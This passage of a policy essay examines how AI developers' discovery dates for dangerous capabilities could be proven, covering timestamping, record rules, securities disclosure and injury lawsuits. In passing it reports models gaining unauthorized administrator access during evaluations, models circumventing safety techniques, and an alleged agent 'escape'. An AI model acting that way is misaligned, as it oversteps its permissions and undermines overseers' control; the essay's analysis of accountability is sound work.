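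Trahan has since revised the bill. Two other major proposals have followed, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None of the three had become law by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, so the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois should still apply even if a federal law allows more time.

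The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer would presumably have to submit its test results to get approval, so officials would know that it had those results by the submission date. The developer could still have seen the first worrying score weeks earlier, and officials would have no such date for a model that it used internally and never tried to release.

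The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If they saw test results at the same time as the company's staff, they could confirm the date of a discovery. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it passed this month, developers would remain the only witnesses to most of their discoveries until the middle of 2028.

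## Making the date hard to alter

Developers keep records of their discoveries on their own computers, where someone with enough access can change a file's date without leaving a trace. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, describe a traditional paper record that is harder to fake, a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages that a notary stamps regularly. An inventor who wants to backdate an entry has to disturb the binding or find a blank page. Haber and Stornetta show how to protect digital files at least as well with a trusted timestamp, which is proof from outside the company that a document existed at a given time.

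### One test result, from file to proof

Suppose the invented company's hacking test finishes on the afternoon of day 0. The test software writes a file containing the model version, the elicitation methods, the score and the alert level. The company doesn't want outsiders to read this file, so the software calculates its hash, a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of the score gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash.

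A hash can still reveal the contents of a predictable file. If the file contained only "threshold crossed" or "threshold not crossed", an outsider could hash both phrases and see which one matched. The software should therefore add a long random string to every file before hashing it.

Next, the software sends the hash to a timestamp authority, an outside service that certifies when it received the hash. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a standard procedure. The authority adds the time and a serial number to the hash, digitally signs the result and sends it back as a token. Only the holder of a secret key can make this signature, but anyone can check it. The authority never sees the file, and the token doesn't name the customer, so the company should put its own name in the file.

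A year later, an investigator asks for the test result. She hashes the file herself, compares the hash with the one in the token and checks the authority's signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, this exact file existed on the afternoon of day 0. If someone has since lowered the score, the hashes will differ. The company has to keep the original file unchanged, because the token proves nothing without it and even saving it in a newer format would change the hash.

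The investigator also relies on the authority to be honest and to keep its key secret. Someone who stole the key could make tokens with any date, and nobody could then trust a token signed with that key without other evidence. As a precaution, Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a log of every token it issues, or that customers get tokens from two authorities.

### Chains, trees and public logs

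Haber and Stornetta wanted a system that would work even if the timestamping authority was dishonest. In their scheme, the authority numbers its certificates and includes in each one the hash from the previous request, along with a hash that ties it to the earlier chain. To back-date a file, the authority would have to insert the file's hash into certificates that other customers already hold. To forward-date one, it would need hashes from requests that haven't arrived yet. They argue that its only other option is to fabricate a chain so long that a suspicious investigator gives up following it. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later described an attack on this scheme by colluding parties, as an example of how a procedure can fail even when its algorithms are sound.

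A developer could also use a chain for its own discovery record. Each entry would contain the hash of the one before, so changing the entry for day 0 would break its link to the next. The developer would need an outside timestamp only for the latest hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, consider chains the most straightforward method for laboratory notebooks, where the order of the entries matters as well as their dates.

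Checking one entry in a long chain can mean working through many others. A tree of hashes is faster to check. Suppose the company runs four tests on day 0. It hashes the file from each test, hashes those four hashes in pairs, then hashes the two resulting hashes together. It timestamps only the final hash, called the root. The table uses made-up hashes of three characters instead of 64.

| Item | What the company hashes | Result |
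|---|---|---|
| Hacking test | The file | 7c1 |
| Biology test | The file | e40 |
| Chemistry test | The file | 19f |
| AI research test | The file | b52 |
| First pair | 7c1 and e40 | 3da |
| Second pair | 19f and b52 | 88e |
| Root | 3da and 88e | f06 |

To prove the hacking result, the company gives the investigator the hacking file and two hashes, e40 and 88e. She hashes the file and gets 7c1, hashes that with e40 and gets 3da, and hashes that with 88e and gets f06. This matches the timestamped root, so the hacking file was in the tree on day 0. She learns nothing about the other three results, provided that their files contain random strings. For a tree of a million records, the company would need to give her 20 hashes instead of two.

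Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses the same kind of tree. The logs help a site's owner find out if someone has issued a certificate for that site to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes logs that anyone can inspect and whose operators can prove they have only added entries. Suppose the invented company adds three more records to its tree on day 1. An auditor who kept the old root, f06, needs only one more hash, which covers the three new records. If hashing f06 with that hash gives the new root, the first four records are unchanged.

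Laurie and colleagues note that such a log could hold any kind of data, so it could hold the hashes of discovery records. Developers would need a reason to use it. The plan is for browsers to eventually reject certificates that aren't in a log. A regulator could similarly refuse to accept a discovery date as evidence of prompt reporting unless the developer had logged it at the time.

The log's operator could still cheat by showing one version to the regulator and another to everyone else. Bayer and colleagues proposed defending against this by printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries would then keep copies in many places, and a forger would have to alter all of them.

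Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central authority, in which the hash determines which members of a large group must date and sign it. Someone could cheat by changing the file's random string until the hash picked only accomplices. If half the group is dishonest, this takes about a million attempts on average with 20 witnesses, which is easy for a computer, and about a billion billion with 60. There are too few frontier developers to run this scheme among themselves, but universities, auditors and government institutes could join them.

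### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain date, but the file could have been written earlier. Haber and Stornetta say that a timestamp should generally count only as evidence against back-dating. But a developer that has missed a reporting deadline has more reason to claim that it learned of the danger later than it did. If the invented company timestamps its first entry on day 20, that proves it knew by day 20, but its testers may have known on day 0.

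A company that wants to look careful might be tempted to back-date a record to show that it tested a model before release, or that it set the alert level before seeing the score. Timestamps also stop people from rewriting an embarrassing entry later. Haber and Stornetta point out that companies often don't know at first which documents will turn out to be incriminating. If a company timestamps every document when it creates it, it can't later alter the damaging ones undetected. This would protect an engineer's worried note from day 0, even if nobody thought it important until the attack on the hospital on day 50.

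A company can show that a file isn't older than its stated date by including something unpredictable, such as that morning's root from a public log. The knowledge in the file may still be older, because a tester can run a test on Monday and write it up on Friday. Haber and Stornetta propose making timestamping part of the event itself. In their example, a telephone exchange can't connect a call without data from the previous one. Test software could likewise require the hash of the previous run before starting a new one, and timestamp each result as soon as it appears. This would show that the run happened after the previous one and before its own timestamp.

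A company could also cheat by timestamping two files on the same day, one recording that the model has crossed the threshold and one recording that it hasn't, and later producing whichever is more convenient. Both timestamps would be genuine. A rule could prevent this by requiring the company to put every entry in a single numbered chain and register that chain with the regulator. If the company then lost or deleted a file, its number and hash would remain in the chain, and a court might count the missing file against the company.

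None of these methods detects a false entry, since software can hash an invented score as easily as a real one. A tester could also try a model by hand, outside the logged system. Auditors can look for such omissions by comparing the log with other evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to staff interviews and information about how a company allocates its computing power. An auditor with that information would probably notice an unlogged test as large as OpenAI's hardest hacking tests of Astra, but could easily miss a few prompts typed by an expert.

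Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, an audit can make it riskier for a company to keep a selective record of its discoveries, but it can't guarantee that the record is complete.

### Record rules in medicine, finance and the EU

The US rules for drug makers and stockbrokers are meant to make alterations visible, but they let companies keep the evidence themselves. Under eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called Part 11, a company's computers must log the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record that FDA rules require. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep this log, called an audit trail, for at least as long as the record and let the FDA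 copy it.

Part 11 also requires each electronic signature to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. In a discovery record, this would distinguish the tester who read a score from the manager who approved a conclusion about it. But Part 11 doesn't require an outside timestamp. Its main controls are for systems run by the people responsible for the records, and an administrator who controls the records and the audit trail might be able to alter both.

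Stockbrokers once had to keep their electronic records in a form nobody could overwrite or erase. According to *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, they can now use an audit trail instead. The trail must record who changed or deleted what and when, and allow the broker to re-create the original. Brokers also used to need an outside firm that could retrieve their records for regulators, but one of their own executives can now take on that duty.

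The older broker rules would suit AI developers better, because few outsiders can contradict a developer's account. But giving an outside firm access to weapons test results would create a security risk. A developer could avoid this by keeping the files in storage that nobody can erase and giving the outside firm only their hashes.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), courts presume that the date and time on a "qualified" timestamp from an outside provider are accurate and that nobody has altered the timestamped data. Anyone who disputes the date therefore has to produce evidence against it. Other timestamps don't get this presumption, but courts can't reject them merely because they are electronic or not qualified.

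The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists standards that providers of qualified timestamps can follow to show that they comply. The standards include certified hardware for the secret keys and a yearly test in which experts try to break in. EU rules also require qualified electronic ledgers to keep entries in a unique chronological order and make any later change immediately detectable, according to Better Regulation's *Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024).

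An AI law could require a qualified timestamp for every capability evaluation at little cost. Courts would then presume that the evaluation file existed on the date in the timestamp, but they would still have to decide whether the score in it was accurate.

### Sealed records and the cryptography findings

Some findings are too dangerous to publish, even when outsiders have good reason to ask when a company made them. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

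The companies are also withholding what they call "exact discovery timelines". Their researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months", and the companies reported them to the US government "promptly". Outsiders can't tell whether "promptly" meant a day or six weeks, or which company made its discovery first. The only exact date the companies mention is December 2, when the government made its own announcement. They also plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, by the first half of 2027.

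A sealed record would let outsiders check such claims later. The company writes down the finding, the date and the evidence, locks the file away and timestamps its hash. Once the weak cryptography is out of use, the company opens the file, and anyone can check it against the hash. The government could seal its own record of when the report arrived, and the two dates would show how long the company had waited. Neither company mentions having made a sealed record. (The law would have to settle who could demand to open one, and when.)

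If a developer published a hash only after a discovery, adversaries would know that it had found something that day. The developer could avoid this by publishing a root every day, whether or not it had found anything, so that the root for the day of a major discovery would look like any other.

When the company opens the file, someone still has to check that the finding was real. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two attacks its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

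*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

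A sealed record of an attack should therefore include working code where possible. Even working code would prove only that the company had the attack. To show that a model could find it, the record would also need the model version and a log of the model's work, including any help from people.

### Renewing old timestamps

Timestamps rely on cryptography, so the December findings could affect them too. Haber and Stornetta point out that breaking the hash function behind a timestamp calls all earlier timestamps into question, because a forger could now create backdated ones, whereas breaking the method that protects electronic money transfers leaves earlier transfers valid. A broken signature method similarly casts doubt on tokens that have no other evidence to support them.

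Nobody outside the companies can be sure which timestamps are at risk, because the companies haven't named the affected algorithms. The main hash functions are probably safe. The companies say the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and one of those standards uses signatures built from ordinary hash functions. The older signature methods that many timestamp authorities use are more likely to be vulnerable.

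The remedy is to renew timestamps before anyone can forge them. Under *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), if only the signature method is at risk, the company can get a new timestamp that covers the old one without rehashing the files. If the hash function is at risk, the company must also rehash all the files with a stronger function, because a forger who can produce collisions could pass off a different file as the original. Haber and Stornetta missed this in 1991, when they suggested renewing only the certificate, but corrected the mistake with Bayer a year later.

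Secret discoveries make it hard to know whether a renewal came in time. Suppose the December findings allow someone to forge signatures, and one of the companies made its discovery in September. A token dated March and renewed in December could be genuine, or someone with the attack could have forged it in October. The first people known to have the attack would include staff at two AI developers, whose own discovery records might depend on such tokens. Nothing suggests that either company has forged anything, and both say they have restricted access to the findings. But a court in 2030 would want evidence from before the discovery, and it couldn't tell which evidence qualifies without the date the companies are withholding.

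Chains and printed roots could supply that evidence because they don't depend on signatures. If a newspaper had printed a developer's root in March, the developer could still prove the date of a record in that tree, as long as the hash function remained sound.

Developers that already hold timestamps might as well renew them now with a post-quantum signature rather than wait to learn which algorithms are weak. This takes little work, because they can rehash their whole archive and cover it with one new root. Those that have signed the EU's code must keep their risk management records for at least ten years, and may need to renew their timestamps within that time anyway. The European Commission's standards tie qualified timestamps to an agreed list of cryptographic methods. Updating that list would push providers towards safer methods, but customers would still have to renew the timestamps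 they already hold.

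## Using the date against statements to investors

On day 14, the invented company's chief executive told shareholders that none of its models had shown serious hacking ability. By then, its testers had seen a high score twice and outside experts had confirmed it. If the shareholders sue, the discovery record could be their best evidence, but it wouldn't be enough to win.

### What shareholders have to prove

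Most US suits over misleading statements to investors rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under that section.

| Step | What the shareholders must prove | What the discovery record could show |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statement | The statement was untrue, or misleading because of what it left out | Which results the company had by day 14 |
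| Materiality | A reasonable investor would probably have thought the missing fact important | How strong the evidence was by then |
| Scienter | The speaker intended to deceive or was reckless | Who had told the chief executive, and when |
| Reliance | They traded because of the statement, or at a market price that reflected it | Nothing |
| Loss | They lost money because the statement had hidden the truth | Very little |

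Scienter is often the hardest element to establish. Shareholders must describe facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" of it, and they generally can't demand the company's records until a judge has refused to dismiss the case. A private record of when the developer discovered a capability therefore helps them at this stage only if someone leaks it or a regulator releases it. They could use a published date from the start.

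Securities fraud cases usually depend on what the speaker or other senior officers knew, so the record also has to show that the news reached them. Under consumer product rules, by contrast, a tester's knowledge on day 0 could count as the company's. Midpage's *State of Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021) lists precedents holding that access to the disputed information can support an inference of scienter, and that a company can have scienter through its senior officers.

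The last step may defeat the suit even if the chief executive lied. Shareholders normally point to a fall in the share price when the truth came out, but investors may welcome the news that a model can break into a hardened browser, because it suggests the developer is ahead of its rivals. The price might fall only when a government delays the release or a criminal uses the model.

### When a company may stay silent

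If the chief executive had said nothing on day 14, the shareholders would probably have no case. US law doesn't require companies to disclose every material fact, but they must disclose one if an SEC form asks for it or if leaving it out would make something else they say misleading.

In 2011, SEC staff acknowledged that no disclosure requirement explicitly mentioned hacking, but they thought several existing requirements could cover it, including those on risk factors, legal proceedings and management's discussion of the company's finances (SEC, 2023). Dangerous capabilities are in much the same position today. A developer that discovers one on day 4 might lawfully say nothing until its next quarterly report, and perhaps not even then if the capability isn't material.

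### Uncertain results can be material

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court considered how certain a worrying finding must be to be material to investors. Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy called Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports couldn't be material because they didn't show a statistically significant link.

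The Court unanimously disagreed. According to the National Law Review, it reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so investors may reasonably do the same. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* explains that materiality depends on the "source, content, and context" of the reports. Brecher, in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, emphasizes that shareholders still need "something more" than the existence of reports. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* (2011), the reports about Zicam were material in light of what Matrixx had said about the product's safety.

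According to Arnold & Porter (2011), the defendants also argued that the shareholders hadn't alleged scienter, because the complaint didn't claim that the defendants disbelieved their own statements or had made suspicious share sales. The Court considered the allegations together and found them sufficient. One concerned a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, when Matrixx had run no studies on loss of smell. The ruling only let the case continue, since the Court was deciding whether the shareholders had alleged enough, which is easier to show than fraud (Gibson Dunn, 2011).

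By this reasoning, the invented company couldn't dismiss the day 0 score just because nobody had confirmed it. The source was the company's own test, the content was a score above a preset alert level, and the context would include anything the company had told investors about hacking. The Court had said earlier, in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose that confirming the capability would cut the share price by 20% because the company would have to postpone its main product. Multiplying that 20% by the testers' estimates of 17%, 46% and 77% gives an expected fall of about 3% on day 0, 9% on day 4 and 15% on day 11.

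Courts don't calculate materiality this way, but the figures may help explain why the dispute would change over time. On day 0, the company could plausibly argue that investors wouldn't care about one automated alert, especially if it got many alerts and most were false alarms. By day 14, after the experts' confirmation, that argument would be weak. The early claims that Claude Mythos Preview had made research breakthroughs would probably have been too shaky to matter to investors, unless Anthropic had publicly denied that anyone had made such claims.

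### Risks that have already happened

Public companies must describe their main risks, and their lawyers usually word them as things that "could" happen. Such a warning can mislead investors if the company knows that the risk it describes has already happened.

The leading case is *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned about data security in its annual report of February 2018. Google then discovered a flaw that had exposed users' data. Shareholders alleged that Google and Alphabet chose to conceal the discovery (Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc*, 2021) and stated in later reports that Alphabet's risk factors hadn't materially changed.

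The order of events was crucial because, as *Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021) explains, the risk was hypothetical when Alphabet filed its annual report but "very real" by the time it filed the next quarterly reports. According to Cooley PubCo (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the shareholders had adequately alleged a misleading omission, materiality and scienter. Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to decide whether risk factors must also disclose risks that have already materialized, but the Court declined to hear the case. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

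The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to Facebook in 2023. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.*, it let shareholders challenge a 2016 annual report that presented improper access to users' data as a purely hypothetical risk, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. The court rejected claims about other warnings, including one about security breaches, because the shareholders hadn't alleged that those risks had materialized when Facebook filed the report. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

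Other courts may be more lenient. Mondaq's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* notes that in *Alphabet* the Ninth Circuit declined to follow the Sixth Circuit, which had held that disclosing a risk doesn't imply that it hasn't already happened. The disagreement may matter less for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are based in San Francisco, where the stricter rule applies.

The date that matters depends on how an AI developer words its warning. "Our models could develop dangerous hacking skills" becomes misleading once the company knows that a model has them, while "Criminals could misuse our models" remains hypothetical until a criminal does so, whatever the tests show. If the invented company filed the first warning on day 14, a record of the experts' confirmation on day 11 would be strong evidence against the company. The record would be much weaker evidence if the company had filed the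 second warning, though shareholders could still argue that it had hidden how likely misuse had become.

In *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, the law firm Morrison & Foerster advises companies to consider adding a disclaimer that describing a risk doesn't mean it hasn't already materialized. The disclaimer might be a partial defence in court, but it would give investors no information about whether the danger is real.

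### The four-day rule for cyber incidents

A public company must report some events before its next quarterly filing. Under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K, it must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material. That determination may come long after the company discovered the incident.

The SEC originally proposed that companies also disclose when they discovered the incident. One commenter objected that this could confuse investors if a company had known about an incident for some time but only recently learned the fact that made it material. The final rule requires companies to disclose the incident's "timing" instead. This is less useful to someone checking for delay, who needs to know when the company found out.

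As a safeguard, the SEC instead requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. If a board committee makes the decision, the company can't deliberately postpone the meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. It also can't extend its internal deadlines or change the criteria for telling management to put off the decision. A company that knows attackers have reached its most important systems may have to decide before it has finished investigating.

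Item 1.05 covers incidents involving a company's own information systems, so the theft of a model could qualify but a high test score wouldn't. If the SEC extended the same timing to capabilities, and the invented company's committee decided on Sunday, day 20, that the capability was material, the disclosure would be due on Thursday, day 24. If the committee could normally have met on day 11 but someone deliberately postponed the meeting, the SEC could argue that disclosure was due by day 17. To prove this, the SEC would need dated records of the experts' report, the committee's usual schedule and the request to postpone.

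Investors would learn of the danger before the release in either case, but so would potential attackers. Item 1.05 lets a company delay disclosure if the US Attorney General determines disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first two delays can last up to 30 days each, and a final delay for national security can last up to 60 days in extraordinary circumstances. A rule for dangerous capabilities would need at least as much flexibility. The company can also warn the government immediately, because the SEC says sharing information with officials isn't in itself a finding of materiality.

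Companies don't use Item 1.05 often. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed cyber incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Of these, 15 used Item 1.05 and 26 used an item for voluntary disclosures, which don't require a finding of materiality. Many of the incidents may have been minor, or companies may have been reluctant to call them material.

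The rule may not last. In April 2026, five banking and securities trade associations asked the SEC to rescind or significantly narrow it, freewritings.law reports. The rule apparently remained in use on December 1, when the financial data company Equibles published *What Companies Tell Investors After a Cyberattack*, a study of Item 1.05 filings.

### Trading between day 0 and day 35

Suppose a tester at the invented company, whose shares trade publicly, sees the rerun on Friday, day 4, and sells her shares on Monday. Employees generally may not trade their company's shares while they have material information that the public lacks. The company hasn't broken any disclosure rule by staying silent, but the tester may have committed insider trading.

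Her defence would probably be that a 46% chance of a dangerous capability wasn't material. Under *Matrixx*, she couldn't rely only on the lack of confirmation. Her position would be worse if she had sold after the experts reported on day 11. The ban also applies to buying, so an employee who expected the capability to impress investors couldn't lawfully buy shares to profit from that. The ban could continue after the release on day 35, because the company might not announce what the model can do.

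A discovery record could show that the tester opened the result at 3 p.m. on Friday and placed her order on Monday morning. It could also help clear a colleague who sold on the same day but had no access to the result. For this purpose, the record must list everyone who saw the result, because the person who traded may not have run the test.

Executives often sell shares under plans that they adopt in advance, which can protect them if they later learn something important. To get this protection under Rule 10b5-1, directors and officers must certify in writing when they adopt the plan that they have no material inside information. If an officer signed on day 12 and the record showed that she received the experts' report on day 11, the certificate would become evidence against her.

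When the SEC adopted Item 1.05, it declined to add a new ban on trading before disclosure. It agreed with commenters that the risk of insider trading was low because so little time passes between a material incident and its disclosure. That reasoning doesn't apply to AI capabilities, which have no such disclosure deadline. A developer could bar everyone with access to a result from trading as soon as a score passes the alert level.

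### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 makes these rules much more relevant to frontier developers. The company submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 registration statement on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026) and published the filing on October 26. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the filing's 335 pages were devoted to risk factors.

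Several of those risks concern capabilities. Anthropic warned that its models could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also stated some dangers as facts. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

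After *Alphabet*, it is safer to describe past incidents as facts. The passages open to challenge are those that still use "may". Anthropic acknowledged that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. It said that its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how well they follow their developer's intentions, "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A shareholder could ask whether that ability had already declined.

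Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Webull. Anyone considering the shares in October could have read the report, so it would be hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden the change. A stronger claim would need an unpublished result that Anthropic's staff had recorded before the offering. The fears that employees described to Axios in November might lead a lawyer to look for such a result, but they don't establish that one exists.

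People who bought shares in the offering wouldn't have to prove scienter. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable if its registration statement, when it takes effect, contains a material misstatement or omits material facts needed to keep it from misleading, even if nobody intended to deceive. If the invented company's registration statement took effect on day 12 and denied that its models had serious hacking skills, its chief executive's ignorance of the tests would be no defence for the company. Investors would need the discovery record only to prove that the evidence existed by day 12.

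Readers disagree about how frank Anthropic's filing is. Mills calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary. A court would care less about the tone than about whether Anthropic left out particular facts it had at the time.

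Shareholders do not appear to have sued a developer for hiding a dangerous capability. One of the closest cases, described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, is a suit on Alphabet's behalf that accuses its board of ignoring red flags about copyright and biometric data in AI training. The SEC penalized two investment advisers in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI, and its other best-known cases over AI claims do not concern hidden dangerous capabilities either.

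### Protection for shareholders and for everyone else

The major recent lawsuits over AI safety rely on laws that protect the public. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 and later accused it of having "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Four days before the attorney general sued, several nonprofits sued five developers under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI discovered its agents' July escape only days after it happened. If that is right, OpenAI's time to report under many rules would have started days after the escape.

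Securities law gives no claim to non-investors whom a model might harm. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company told everyone else little about the risks they face, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The State of AI points out that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. An attack that costs a hospital $10 million might not matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions. Even if shareholders sued and won, the hospital's patients would receive none of the compensation.

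The objection is right about who gets the money, but materiality isn't purely financial. Under the SEC's 2023 rule, an incident can be material because of harm to a company's reputation or the scope or nature of harm to customers and others. A developer that presents itself to investors as unusually safe gives them more reason to care about such harms.

Investor law also requires public companies to maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting important information to the executives who decide what to disclose. In 2021 the SEC penalized First American, a title insurance company, for failing to maintain them, and it didn't have to show that the executives had lied. A journalist had asked the company about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, and the executives who then made public statements didn't know that security staff had identified the flaw months earlier.

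Disclosure controls give a publicly traded AI developer a legal reason to report a dangerous test result to its executives, and the messages reporting it will normally be dated. The main weakness is that the controls cover only information the company may have to disclose to investors. Enforcement is also uncertain, since in November 2025 the SEC dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds over cybersecurity disclosures.

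Developers could make the controls more useful by adding their alert levels to them. Any score above an alert level would then go to the people who prepare the company's filings, with the test date and the name of the person who first read the score. The company's lawyers would still have to decide whether investors needed to know, but the chief executive's staff could check these records before the next call with shareholders.

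## Using the date in injury lawsuits

If a criminal used the invented company's model to attack a hospital on day 50, the injured patients could sue under state laws on negligence and defective products. The company's knowledge matters a lot to some of these claims and hardly at all to others.

| Claim or rule | Why the company's knowledge matters | What the date could change |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Reasonable care depends on what the company knew or should have known | How many days it had to act |
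| Failure to warn | The danger must have been known or knowable | Whether it could have warned anyone before release |
| Duty after sale | New information can create a new duty | When it should have warned people or changed the product |
| Strict liability for a defective design | It usually doesn't | Usually nothing |
| Punitive damages | The company must have consciously disregarded the danger | Whether managers knew before they approved the release |
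| Time limit for suing | Hiding a danger can extend the limit | Whether a late suit can go ahead |

### Care, warnings and time limits

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is hurt as a result. The invented company couldn't defend itself just by showing that other developers also ignore a first high score. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that US courts consider what is reasonable as well as what is customary. Its example is a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

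Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that, if the invented company's model can hack, there is a 5% chance that someone will soon steal it and cause $500 million of damage. The expected loss is then $25 million multiplied by the testers' estimate of the probability that it can hack. That comes to about $4 million on day 0 (17%), $12 million on day 4 (46%) and $19 million on day 11 (77%).

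Tighter security costing $10 million would therefore have been worthwhile from day 4, and the thief didn't copy the model until day 9. But if the testers learned nothing new from the rerun, their estimate stayed at 17% until day 11, and the company could argue that it had no duty to spend the money before the theft. Restricting access to a few employees for $1 million would have been justified from day 0 in either case. Juries rarely make such calculations, but they do consider what a defendant knew when it chose to wait.

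The company would also point out that a criminal carried out the attack. That defence often fails when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless, and a dated hacking test is good evidence that the company foresaw hacking. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate, and they want a similar rule for AI.

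Claims for failure to warn also depend on knowledge, even where courts call them strict liability. In California, the danger must have been known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. A warning on the model's website wouldn't have helped the patients, who weren't the company's customers, and might have attracted the attacker. A useful warning would have gone to hospitals or the makers of vulnerable software, but a court would first have to decide that the company owed them one.

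When a danger is discovered only after release, many states require the seller to warn people if a reasonable seller would. That depends on how serious the risk is and whether the seller can reach the people affected. Courts are much more reluctant to require a recall. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can restrict it within hours, so a jury may expect more of it than of a carmaker. A developer that has published its model's weights can warn people but can't get the copies back.

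The time limit for suing usually depends on what the victim knew. California gives people two years for most personal injury claims, but that period can start later if they had no reason to suspect what caused the injury. The hospital's patients would know about the attack on day 50, but they might not learn for a year that an AI model had helped the attacker. If the company had deliberately hidden the model's role, a court could extend the limit further. The discovery record would then be evidence that the company knew of the dangerous capability and so had something to hide.

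### Ford's crash tests

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, depend most heavily on what a company's managers knew. A well-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (Tamura, 1981), a California appeals court's decision about the Ford Pinto. In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured.

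Ford had crash-tested the design before selling it. The fuel tank leaked in 21-mile-per-hour tests of prototypes and a production car. Improvements costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray's.

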